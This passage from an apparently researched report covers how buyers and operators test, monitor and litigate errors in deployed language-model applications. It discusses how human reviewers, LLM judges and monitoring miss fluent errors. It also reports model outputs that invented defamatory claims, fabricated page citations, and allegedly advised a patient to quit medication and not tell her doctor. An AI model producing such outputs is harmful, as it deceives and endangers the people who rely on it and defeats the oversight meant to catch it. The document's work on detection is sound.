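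Reviewers should write down the right answers, or the points a good answer must contain, before they see the application's output. In experiments described earlier, people, including physicians, often gave up a correct answer after seeing a model's wrong one. A reviewer who starts from the application's answer and looks for faults is in much the same position as a training-time rater.

Some checks are largely independent of how an answer looks, and these are the most valuable for finding errors that fooled raters.

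| Check | What it can catch in a polished answer | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Run code on tests that the model did not write | Crashes and wrong results | Faults in situations that no test covers |
| Reconcile totals with the accounts | Missing or invented amounts | Correct amounts in the wrong category |
| Look up every cited source | Sources that don't exist, altered quotations | Subtle misreadings of real sources |
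| Compare a summary with the original, point by point | Inventions, wrong details and omissions | Errors in the original |

These checks cover only the result, and an application can give a right answer even when one of its steps has failed. IMDA mentions systems that fetch irrelevant documents but still answer correctly, perhaps because the model could answer without them. Such a system may fail on other questions, so IMDA recommends testing the search step separately.

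### Correcting an LLM judge's count

Many tasks can't be checked mechanically, and expert reviewers are expensive. Buyers can use an LLM judge to grade thousands of answers cheaply, but judges also make mistakes. IMDA warns that judges may have the same weaknesses as the application they grade and may prefer longer answers. It says they should supplement human experts, not replace them. The work on user feedback also showed that judges can prefer a well-written answer that still contains the error a user complained about.

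If the buyer knows how often the judge is wrong, it can correct the count. The judge flags some real errors and also some right answers, so

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true error rate, with sensitivity again measured on wrong answers and specificity on right ones, gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

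*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Suppose a judge flags 6% of answers, and it catches 60% of errors (its sensitivity) and passes 98% of right answers (its specificity). The true error rate is then (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02), or about 6.9%. In 1,000 answers, the judge would flag about 41 of the 69 errors, miss the other 28, and wrongly flag 19 right answers. The raw 6% is close to the true rate only because the false alarms offset most of the missed errors.

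The result depends heavily on the judge's sensitivity. If the judge catches only 30% of the errors this application makes, the same 6% flagged implies a true error rate of 14.3%. The buyer could easily overestimate sensitivity by measuring it on clumsy errors when the application makes fluent ones.

The buyer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human-graded answers, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a formula for a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. (The paper applies the two terms to right answers instead of errors, so its sensitivity is the specificity used here.) Suppose the 60% sensitivity was measured on 100 wrong answers and the 98% specificity on 100 right ones, and the judge then grades 1,000 new answers. The formula gives a 95% interval for the error rate of zero to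 about 12%, which is too wide to decide most purchases.

If people had simply graded 200 randomly chosen answers and found 14 errors, the interval would be about 4% to 11%. In this example the judge makes the estimate worse, even though it graded 1,000 more answers. Lee and colleagues show that a corrected judge gives more reliable estimates than human grading alone only for some combinations of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. To make better use of the human grades, they suggest starting with about ten right and ten wrong answers, then using the remaining grades on whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. Here that would be the right answers, which are so numerous that a small error in the specificity changes the estimate a great deal.

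A buyer also can't safely measure a judge's accuracy on one product and apply the result to others. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one and is the denominator of the correction formula. A J of 1 means the judge is perfect, and zero means it flags right and wrong answers equally often. On biology questions, a Mistral Large judge had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's, and the second figure was not clearly different from zero. When Fiedler applied one model's calibration to both, at least one comparison gave a confident result in favor of the worse model. So a buyer who compares two vendors, or an old version with a new one, needs human-graded answers from each.

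### Planting errors to test the checker

To measure sensitivity, the buyer needs answers known to be wrong. At an error rate of 6.9%, a random sample would need about 1,450 answers to include 100 errors, and the people grading it would miss the errors that fooled them. The buyer can instead insert known errors into correct answers and count how many the judge or the reviewers find.

*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) planted errors to test a language model that checked facts people had copied from research documents into a table. The researchers entered wrong publication dates for ten documents, and the model approved nine of them. It did not detect when they swapped two columns or two rows, which put wrong information into 40 cells. It also missed three of four random pieces of text, and for two of those it cited page numbers where the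 text supposedly appeared, which could mislead a buyer who read only the model's report.

Planted errors should be subtle, or the checker will appear better than it is. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), an audit of models as reviewers of scientific papers, provides useful examples. One edit changed a "2.25×" speed-up to "2.5×" in one place and left the right figure elsewhere. Others strengthened claims beyond the evidence or reversed conclusions. None of these changes makes the text read worse. Still, an application's own errors may differ from the ones its buyer thinks of planting, so this test probably overstates the checker's performance on some kinds of error.

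### Estimating what two reviewers missed

A buyer can estimate the number of undetected errors by having two reviewers check the same answers separately. Suppose the first finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 18 of the second's 24, or 75%. If that reviewer also found 75% of all errors, then there are

30 × 24 / 18 = 40

errors in all. The reviewers found 36 different ones between them (30 + 24 − 18), so they missed four.

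Software engineers use this method, called capture–recapture, to decide when they can stop inspecting a document. The two-reviewer version works even if one reviewer is better than the other, but it assumes that the errors one reviewer finds are no more likely than the rest to be found by the other. Fluent errors break this assumption because they fool both reviewers. Suppose each reviewer finds 90% of 40 obvious errors and 10% of 60 fluent ones.

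| | Obvious errors | Fluent errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually present | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Found by each reviewer | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| Found by both | 32.4 | 0.6 | 33 |

The formula gives 42 × 42 / 33, or about 53 errors. The reviewers found 51 different ones, so the buyer would conclude that they missed two or three, but they missed 49. They agreed closely because both found the easy errors, not because they were thorough. Training-time raters have the same problem, since two raters who agree that an answer is good may both have been swayed by its style.

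Adding reviewers improves the estimate somewhat. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four as the minimum number of reviewers for a usable estimate, and *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that account for some bugs being harder to find than others. But no version can count errors that every reviewer is certain to miss.

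Adding a different kind of check helps more than adding another reader. Suppose the second reviewer looks up every source and finds 80% of both the obvious and the fluent errors. The two lists then share 33.6 errors, and the formula gives 42 × 80 / 33.6 = 100. This estimate is correct because the second reviewer's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on how convincing the error is.

### Setting the pass rule

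The buyer must also decide how many cases to test and how many failures to allow. The simplest rule is to allow none. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance that *n* random cases contain no error is 0.99^*n*. That chance falls below 5% at 299 cases, so a buyer who finds no errors in 299 random cases can rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

That calculation assumes the reviewers find every error. If they find only a share of them, the chance that a case reveals an error is the error rate multiplied by their sensitivity, and the test has to be larger:

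n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − error rate × sensitivity)

| Share of errors that reviewers find | Cases needed, with no error found, to rule out a 1% error rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 299 |
| 40% | 748 |
| 20% | 1,497 |
| 10% | 2,995 |

Shaw and Nave's participants rejected about 40% of wrong answers when they received money and feedback. If a buyer runs only 299 cases with reviewers who catch 40% of errors, an application with a 1% error rate has a 30% chance of passing, compared with 5% if the reviewers caught every error.

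A rule that allows no failures can also reject good products. An application with an error rate of 0.1% would fail a 299-case test about a quarter of the time. Allowing one failure makes this much less likely, but the test then needs 473 cases to give the same assurance, even if reviewers catch every error.

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These sizes can expose common faults, but 50 cases without an error rule out only error rates above about 6%, and 200 rule out only those above about 1.5%. IMDA also says that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts. The formula above gives about 92,000, and 10,000 prompts would have only a 63% chance of containing a failure.

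Ontario's two recordings per vendor were far too few to rank the vendors. A system that made serious errors in 30% of its notes would still have a 49% chance of producing two notes without any. But the recordings were enough to show a general problem. If all 20 systems made mistakes on just two recordings, such mistakes can't have been rare, at least in consultations like those.

### Running a limited pilot

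A test set can't show how staff will use the application or what customers will ask it, so the last step is a small trial where errors do little harm. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that teams often release an AI agent to their own employees first, because mistakes do less damage there and experts are at hand. One team's agent could investigate software incidents and write reports for engineers but could not change the live system.

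During the pilot, a reviewer should check a random sample of all outputs, not just the ones that users question. Suppose the application produces 2,000 outputs, 60 of them wrong, and users notice and report 12. Counting only the reports gives an error rate of 0.6%. A reviewer who checks 300 random outputs against the sources and catches 90% of the errors in them will find about eight, which gives roughly the true rate of 3%.

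A passing result applies only to the version the buyer tested. Pan and colleagues report that a newer model can break an application that worked with the old one, and that some teams keep older models running for this reason. The buyer should therefore repeat the test when the vendor changes the model, as well as monitoring quality after launch.

### How organisations test in practice

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had built AI agents and surveyed practitioners responsible for 86 systems in use or in a pilot. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test cases with expected outputs. They relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring, which can miss errors that users don't notice. The other five teams had built their own test sets, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

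In the survey, 74% relied on people to check outputs, 52% used an LLM judge and 42% used fixed rules. Only 31 respondents answered this question, so each figure could be off by about 15 points. The researchers recruited respondents largely through their professional networks and AI events, so the sample probably overrepresents capable teams. The checkers were experts, operators or users, and the survey did not measure how many errors they caught.

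Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge combined it with human review. The judge gave each response a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample matters most because a convincing error is likely to get a high score.

The kind of work largely determined what teams could check. Teams building coding agents could compile the program and run tests. A team whose agents handled insurance approvals learned about some errors only from delayed consequences, such as financial losses or patients waiting for approval. Some teams also had trouble finding test data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling it.

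Independent testing before launch also seems to be uncommon. In 2025 a pilot scheme in Singapore matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that almost all of the applications were already in production, mostly with people checking the output. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that the organisers concluded human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. The foundation also noted that much current testing concerns the safety of the underlying models, not the reliability of finished applications, so a buyer can't assume that someone else has already tested the product for the job it will do.

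### Whether the model's developer hears about it

A business that finds an error can usually deal with it without involving the company that trained the model. In 17 of Pan and colleagues' 20 cases, the application ran on a closed model from an outside developer or a similar proprietary source, and 14 teams used their models without further training. They made their systems more reliable by rewriting the instructions, limiting what the agent could do and requiring human approval.

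Some contracts also keep evidence of faults out of training. One team that handled medical records had an agreement that its model provider would not train on user data. Such a clause protects patients, but it also means the developer won't automatically learn about a fault from the team's data. The team can still report the fault separately, though it is unclear how often businesses do so.

Ontario's Auditor General made five recommendations about scribes, all to Supply Ontario. Under them, Supply Ontario would give accuracy more weight, set minimum scores, require live demonstrations and have vendors add a step in which doctors confirm that they have reviewed the notes. None would require Supply Ontario to report the wrong drug names to the developers of the underlying models. These measures could protect patients in Ontario, but a hospital elsewhere that buys a product built on the same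 model would have to find the errors for itself.

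## What does quality tracking catch once an application is in use?

An acceptance test covers one version of an application on one set of cases. After launch, customers ask new questions, staff edit the instructions and the vendor replaces the model. Production monitoring, which means continuing to measure quality in real use, can show that an application has got worse. It is much worse at catching errors that were present at launch, as errors that fooled raters usually are, because they come from training.

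Ordinary software monitoring checks that a system responds quickly and doesn't crash, which reveals little about whether its answers are right. A machine-learning system can stay available and return technically valid responses while their quality gets worse, as Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*.

### The parts of a monitoring system

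Quality tracking depends on a log. For each output, the business should record the request, any documents the application fetched, the answer, and the versions of the model and instructions. Without the versions, nobody can tell whether a rise in errors began with a new model or with an edit to the instructions.

Auditors then check a random sample of outputs, and they may sample more heavily where errors do more harm. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, 500 of them about refunds. Auditors check 100 refund answers and find ten errors, then check 100 of the others and find one. The error rate in the sample is 5.5%, but refund answers make up half the sample and only 5% of the traffic. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of traffic gives an overall estimate of 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1%, or 1.45%.

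An LLM judge can grade far more answers than people can, but its counts need correcting for its mistakes. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical-support assistant at a government agency that sends no data outside. A much larger model, running slowly on the same machine, grades the assistant's live answers in batches. The agency bases decisions on the totals for each application, but a person must confirm any individual verdict before the agency changes the assistant's documents in response. This seems sensible, since a judge that is often wrong about individual answers can still reveal a trend.

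Outcome measures record what happened after the AI answered, such as a customer reopening a support ticket, an appeal reversing a decision, or a programmer reverting a code change. These events can reveal answers that read well but failed in use, and a business can count them across all its traffic without paying auditors.

A gradual rollout limits the damage from a bad new version. *Natural Language Processing* (2026) describes a "canary" method, in which the new version handles 5–10% of requests at first and gets more only if its speed, error rate and quality hold up. Both versions run at the same time, so a change in what customers ask affects them equally. A business can also run the new version in "shadow mode", where it processes live requests but nobody receives its answers. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026) includes both methods in a release process for systems that help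 detect fraud and money laundering.

When any of these checks confirms a fault, staff should add it to the test set that every later version has to pass.

### How long it takes to detect a rise in errors

Suppose an application's error rate rises from 2% to 3%. Auditors compare a sample from before the change with one from after it. The standard formula for the number of outputs they need in each period is

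n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The answer is about 3,800 outputs in each period. At 200 audits a day, the business would need 19 days after the change, provided it already had an equally large sample from before.

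This assumes that auditors recognise every error. If they find only some, both rates look lower and the gap between them shrinks.

| Share of errors that auditors find | Rise that they see | Outputs to audit in each period | Days at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% → 3% | 3,800 | 19 |
| 40% | 0.8% → 1.2% | 9,700 | 48 |
| 10% | 0.2% → 0.3% | 39,100 | 196 |

At 10,000 answers a day, the extra percentage point means 100 more wrong answers a day, or about 1,900 in 19 days and 4,800 in 48 days.

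Auditors detect larger faults much sooner. If the error rate jumps from 2% to 6%, careful auditors need to check about 370 outputs, which takes two days. A long record also helps, because a business that already knows very precisely that the old rate was 2% can detect a rise to 3% with about 1,750 new outputs, in nine days.

An LLM judge makes more mistakes but can grade more answers. Suppose it catches 40% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of right answers. The false alarms raise the number of answers needed in each period to about 31,000, but a judge that grades all 10,000 answers a day reaches that number in just over three days. However, the share of answers flagged also changes if the judge is more or less accurate on the new version's answers.

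Outcome measures need even more data because most of the events they count aren't caused by the model's errors. Suppose customers reopen 5% of tickets that the assistant answered correctly and 30% of those it got wrong. When the error rate rises from 2% to 3%, the share of reopened tickets rises only from 5.5% to 5.75%. Detecting that increase takes about 133,000 tickets in each period, or 13 days at 10,000 a day, plus the time customers take to reopen them.

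Many rollouts are probably too short for auditors to detect subtle errors. If a canary lasts three days and auditors check 100 outputs a day from each version, they have only about a 12% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%. They would have an 80% chance only if the new version's error rate reached nearly 7%.

Testing repeatedly also produces false alarms. A business that runs a separate test every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes. Naveed and colleagues list badly set thresholds among the common problems of monitoring, because engineers who get too many alerts start to ignore them. Using a stricter threshold to cut the false-alarm rate to 1% lengthens the audit in the first row of the table from 19 days to 28.

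*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that monitoring should use explicit statistical tests of this kind, with separate tests for a change in the incoming data and for a decline in performance. The distinction matters because either can happen without the other. For example, customers can start asking different questions without the answers getting worse.

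### Why a constant error raises no alarm

All these calculations compare two periods or two versions. If 3% of answers have been wrong since launch, the error rate is 3% in both periods, and there is no rise to detect however many outputs auditors check. Suppose an assistant has told customers the wrong notice period for cancelling a contract since its first day. The judge's grades and the number of reopened tickets have always reflected that error, so they look normal and might not visibly change until somebody fixes it.

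Quality tracking is less likely to catch an error that was there from the start if the business takes its baseline from the application's own early output, because the baseline then includes the error. A model update gives the business another chance to catch it. Comparing the old and new versions can reveal the error if only one of them makes it, but not if both do, as with an A/B test.

To find a constant error, auditors have to compare answers with the truth rather than with last month's answers. This can take far less data than detecting a small change. With a constant error rate of 3%, a single day's 200 audited outputs would contain about six errors. Auditors who recognise only 40% of them will see two or three and estimate the rate at about 1.2%. If everyone at the company has the notice period wrong, auditors will miss every error about it, though they could catch these on the first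 day by looking up the contract.

A company can also have staff handle a random share of the work without the model and compare outcomes. A constant error by the model could then show up as a higher rate of reopened tickets, but the comparison misses errors that customers never discover. In Pan and colleagues' survey of deployed agents, 39% of respondents had compared their agent with an alternative such as existing software or human work, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed.

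A single incident can expose a constant error that no chart would show. If an appeal reverses one decision and staff trace the error to a rule that the model has always misapplied, they can search the log for every other case it affected. A business that only counts reversals would not have the information to do this.

### What organisations find in practice

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, with more than 250 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results and describes best practices and validated methods as still at an early stage. Participants said they lacked reliable right answers to check outputs against, and asked how to set baselines and the thresholds that should trigger a review. One said it was unclear what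 the plan was once monitoring had found an anomaly. These are practitioners' opinions, so they show where people have trouble but not how often monitoring fails.

There is also little evidence that monitoring works. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported only offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluated the monitoring in live use. Most of the unevaluated claims came from monitoring tools' websites. One vendor says it has monitored more than ten billion model outputs, but that doesn't show how many faults its tool found or missed. Software does most of the detecting and alerting, but people still do much of the setup and investigation.

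Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The figure covers AI tools in general, not just language models. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) warns that user complaints and serious incident reports are unlikely to be enough on their own for generative AI.

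*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes in detail the faults in one running system, a personal assistant that used language models in about 40 scheduled jobs. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 other automated checks, but over eight weeks Wu documented 22 incidents that had gone unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In one, an error page got into the system's stored data, and a language model turned it into an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis". The assistant delivered the analysis in a routine digest, and no check flagged it.

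A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of these faults. But Wu included only incidents in which every automated indicator had looked normal for a time, so the study can't show what share of all faults automated checks missed. It also excludes faults that nobody has found yet. Wu built the system and classified the incidents with help from Anthropic's Claude, and no independent reviewer checked the classifications.

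Turning past incidents into automated checks protects well against repeats but may do little against new kinds of error. In a review of 15 incidents, Wu found that the automated checks had prevented none of them but could block 87% from recurring. The checks can also fail. Wu discovered that 67 of them had been running empty commands for months, and now deliberately breaks the system to confirm that each alarm goes off.

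Large developers have had similar trouble. Anthropic had promised continuous checks, but it still relied heavily on complaints to discover that Claude Code had got worse in 2026.

### Tracing a fault through an agent's steps

An AI agent may search for documents, extract figures, run calculations and write a report, with each step relying on the ones before. If it misreads a currency in step 3, the mistake may not show until the total looks odd in step 25. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails, whereas an agent can carry on to a wrong result.

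Small error rates also add up. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a serious mistake, 10% of ten-step runs and 26% of thirty-step runs will contain at least one. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long simulated editing jobs in 52 professional fields. By the end, three of the leading models of early 2026 had corrupted an average of 25% of document content. The errors were sparse but severe and built up silently, so someone spot-checking a few passages could easily have missed them.

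Even when a business knows that a run failed, the cause can be hard to find. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and looks for the earliest one if there are several. In the example above, that is the misread currency, even if later steps also contain mistakes.

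Three experts labelled 184 failures this way. It took them about 84 hours in total, or roughly 27 minutes per failure. At that rate, tracing 100 failures a day would take more than 45 hours of expert work. The experts were also unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels.

Language models can do some of this tracing, and they have improved since 2025, when the best method in Zhang and colleagues' study found the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The best result for finding the exact step was 52% on short records, averaging nine steps, and 39% on longer ones, averaging 29. Judging by the percentages, the longer set contained only 28 records, so the 39% figure is imprecise. Models were better at identifying which of several cooperating agents was responsible,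 with a best result of 82% on the longer records.

A common mistake is to blame the step where the problem appears. In *AgentTrace* (2026), this mistake accounted for 47.4% of a language model's wrong diagnoses. A developer relying on such a diagnosis might rewrite the instructions for the final report and leave the currency error in place.

Specialised methods may help narrow the search. *FALAT* (2026) found the exact step in 46.0% of automatically generated records and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones, and its misses were usually close to the right step. Zheng and colleagues found that small models hold more information about the faulty step than their answers show. On the short records, a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of one seven-billion-parameter model found the step 47.6% of the time, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. A business could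 use an open model this way to read the logs of an agent that runs on a closed one, but it would first need labelled failures to train the classifier.

All these methods start with a run that somebody already knows has failed. They can help a developer confirm and trace the fault, but they don't help if the final report is wrong and everyone believes it.

Many teams avoid the problem by keeping runs short. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Short runs leave fewer steps to search for a mistake and give a person more chances to spot it before it spreads, although that person can still approve a convincing error.

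### Private logs and changing models

The business that uses an application and the company that trained its model usually hold different parts of the evidence. The business can see that a customer reopened a ticket but may know little about how the developer trained the model, while the developer may never learn about the ticket. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that developers don't know how their models are being used unless the businesses that deploy them monitor this and report it.

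Companies have good reasons not to share logs. According to research that Rao and colleagues cite, logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and promises of privacy to business customers may also prevent sharing. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential or sensitive data. An organisation can check its answers without exposing them if the judge runs on its own machine, as it does at the agency in *RAGAL*.

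Some AI use leaves no record at the business. Participants in the NIST workshops pointed out that employees may use AI services through personal accounts even when their employer provides an approved tool. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, face a similar problem because there may be no central company that can see how people use them.

Vendors also change their models. NIST's participants found it hard to keep their monitoring up to date with rapid releases. If auditors find 40% of errors, and so need 48 days to detect a small decline, they will never collect enough data on one version when the vendor updates the model every 30 days. They can combine data from several versions, but then a decline in one may not show in the average.

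A business can avoid changes from model updates by keeping an older model running for as long as the vendor supports it. It can also ask the application the same questions every day, which makes a change in the answers easier to spot and may reveal an update that the vendor didn't announce. But this test covers only the questions that the business thought to include, and it can't catch a wrong answer that staff recorded as right when they wrote the test.

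## Do lawsuits and liability bring errors to light, and how late?

A claimant in court can make a company answer an accusation, hand over records and, if the claim succeeds, pay for the harm. No other kind of deployment feedback has this force. A thumbs-down from a user, for example, can't make a developer investigate. But a claimant must first suffer a loss, connect it with an AI system's output and decide that suing is worth the trouble.

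### What a claim needs

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. The airline didn't allow this, and it refused the refund. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and won by proving five things (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024).

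| What Moffatt had to prove | How Moffatt proved it | Why other AI errors may fail |
|---|---|---|
| The airline owed a duty of care | Moffatt was its customer | The victim may have no dealings with the developer |
| The statement was wrong or misleading | A screenshot, and a web page that contradicted it | The user may never find out, or may not have kept the answer |
| The airline was careless | It had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate | The developer may show that it tested as carefully as its competitors |
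| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | Moffatt bought tickets and applied in time | Warnings may have told the user to check |
| This caused a loss | A difference in fares of C$650.88 | The loss may be tiny, or have several causes |

The cost of suing matters too. Moffatt paid C$125 in fees, which the airline had to refund, and needed no lawyer. If we ignore Moffatt's time, a claim like this is worth bringing if

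p × 650.88 > (1 − p) × 125, or p > 16%

where *p* is the chance of winning. In an ordinary court, with a lawyer who costs $20,000 and no refund of that cost, a claimant with an even chance of winning would need a loss of more than $40,000.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 people the same wrong tax advice and each loses $20. They lose $2 million in total, but none has a reason to sue. A class action could combine their claims, but most of them don't know they lost anything. If the same advice cost one company $2 million, it would probably sue. So whether an error leads to a lawsuit depends on how concentrated the loss is as well as on its size.

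The tribunal's decision provides little evidence about errors that fooled raters, because the chatbot may not have used a language model. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and Moffatt asked the question weeks before ChatGPT came out.

### The cases and their dates

Several of the other early claims concern false statements about a person or a company. According to Walters's brief to the Superior Court of Gwinnett County (2025), a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT on 3 May 2023 about a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as accused of embezzling from the foundation. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, notes that Riehl knew within 90 minutes that this was invented.

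Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, learned of an error after its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Former customers explained that they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general, but no such lawsuit existed.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued Meta and Google. The Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) lists 22 outputs from August to October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google doesn't claim they are true.

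A second group of claims concerns deaths. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a role-playing chatbot after her teenage son's suicide, and in *Raine v. OpenAI*, parents sued after the suicide of their 16-year-old son. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a newer case, filed by Bowen Wan's parents in October 2026. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan for their daughter to stop taking her epilepsy medicine and advised her not to tell her doctor. OpenAI has not yet answered in court.

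The delay in the table runs from the faulty output to the outcome, or to the latest reported stage if the case is still open.

| Case | Faulty output | Who noticed, and when | Filed | Outcome or stage | Delay | Change to the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | November 2022 | Customer, by February 2023 | 2023 | C$812.02 for Moffatt, February 2024 | 15 months | Airline noted the fault for correction in February 2023 |
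| *Walters v. OpenAI* | May 2023 | Journalist, within 90 minutes | June 2023 | OpenAI won, May 2025 | 24 months | None ordered |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Up to February 2024 | Family, after the death | October 2024 | Settled, January 2026 | 23 months | Open-ended chat closed to under-18s, November 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | August 2024 | Starbuck, August 2024 | April 2025 | Settled, August 2025 | 12 months | A first repair, which Meta admitted was inadequate |
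| *Wolf River v. Google* | By late 2024 | Lost customers, late 2024 | March 2025 | Pending in November 2025 | At least 11 months | None reported |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Up to April 2025 | Family, after the death | August 2025 | Pending in December 2026 | Over 19 months | Parental controls, September 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | From October 2023 | Starbuck, December 2023 | October 2025 | Judge refused to dismiss, July 2026 | 33 months | False claims allegedly continued |
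| Two Munich publishers v. Google | By January 2026 | Publishers, by January 2026 | 2026 | Temporary injunction, by early July 2026 | About 5 months | Ordered to stop the false claims |
| *Wan v. OpenAI* | Early 2026 | Family, after the death | October 2026 | Pending | 8 months to filing | GPT-4o withdrawn from the app, February 2026 |

In the cases about false statements, somebody noticed the error long before a court ruled on it. A year before the tribunal's decision, Air Canada responded to a screenshot Moffatt had emailed by admitting that its chatbot had used "misleading words". The tribunal decided who should pay for an error that both sides already knew about.

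Most of the changes also came without a ruling. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app the day after Wan died, eight months before her parents sued. The Munich court is the only one in the table that ordered a company to stop producing a false output. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that Google's search summaries had linked the publishers to a fraud scheme, and that a search in February 2026 gave a similar answer even after the publishers had sent a formal legal warning. The order is preliminary, according to UTS (2026). It concerns claims about two companies, so it won't necessarily make the summaries more accurate about anyone else.

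Lawyers can spend much of a case on arguments that can't show whether the model has a fault. Walters's case reached summary judgment only after OpenAI had filed three motions to dismiss. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* covers an April 2026 ruling on whether a federal suit could run alongside a state suit about the same events. In September OpenAI asked a court to dismiss seven suits over a school shooting in British Columbia, arguing that Canada was a better place to hear them.

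### Deployer or developer?

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a page or a chatbot. The chatbot had linked to a page with the right rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

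The deployer, the business that puts a system in front of customers, paid the whole award. Whether a deployer can recover such a loss from the company that trained the model depends largely on their contract. OpenAI's terms of service, as quoted by AEI, a US think tank, suggest that this would be difficult. They say users must evaluate output for accuracy and shouldn't rely on it as their only source of facts. If the deployer absorbs the loss, it has the strongest reason to act, but it can only rewrite the chatbot's instructions and can't retrain the model.

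### Warnings and fault in defamation

Warnings helped OpenAI defeat Walters. The judge held that a reasonable user in Riehl's position, who had seen repeated warnings and knew that ChatGPT invents things, wouldn't have taken the output as fact without checking. The judge also held that the output hadn't defamed anyone, because Riehl hadn't believed it. Goldman, a law professor, points out that if such warnings are always enough, lawsuits over hallucinations have no chance of succeeding.

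Riehl's alertness therefore weakened the claim. On this reasoning, the strongest defamation claims involve readers who believed the false statement, but those readers don't know there is an error to report. The victim has to learn of it some other way, as Wolf River did when its customers explained why they had left. Victims of defamation usually know the truth and have a reason to dispute the statement, while nobody has the same interest in correcting a false statement about chemistry.

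Delaware law, by contrast, does not require a claimant to show that anyone believed the statement. Judge Meghan Adams refused to consider Google's warnings before the parties had produced evidence of who saw them.

The claimant must also prove fault. In the United States, a private person usually has to show negligence. A public figure has to show "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the publisher is a company, the people in it who are responsible for the publication must have had that state of mind.

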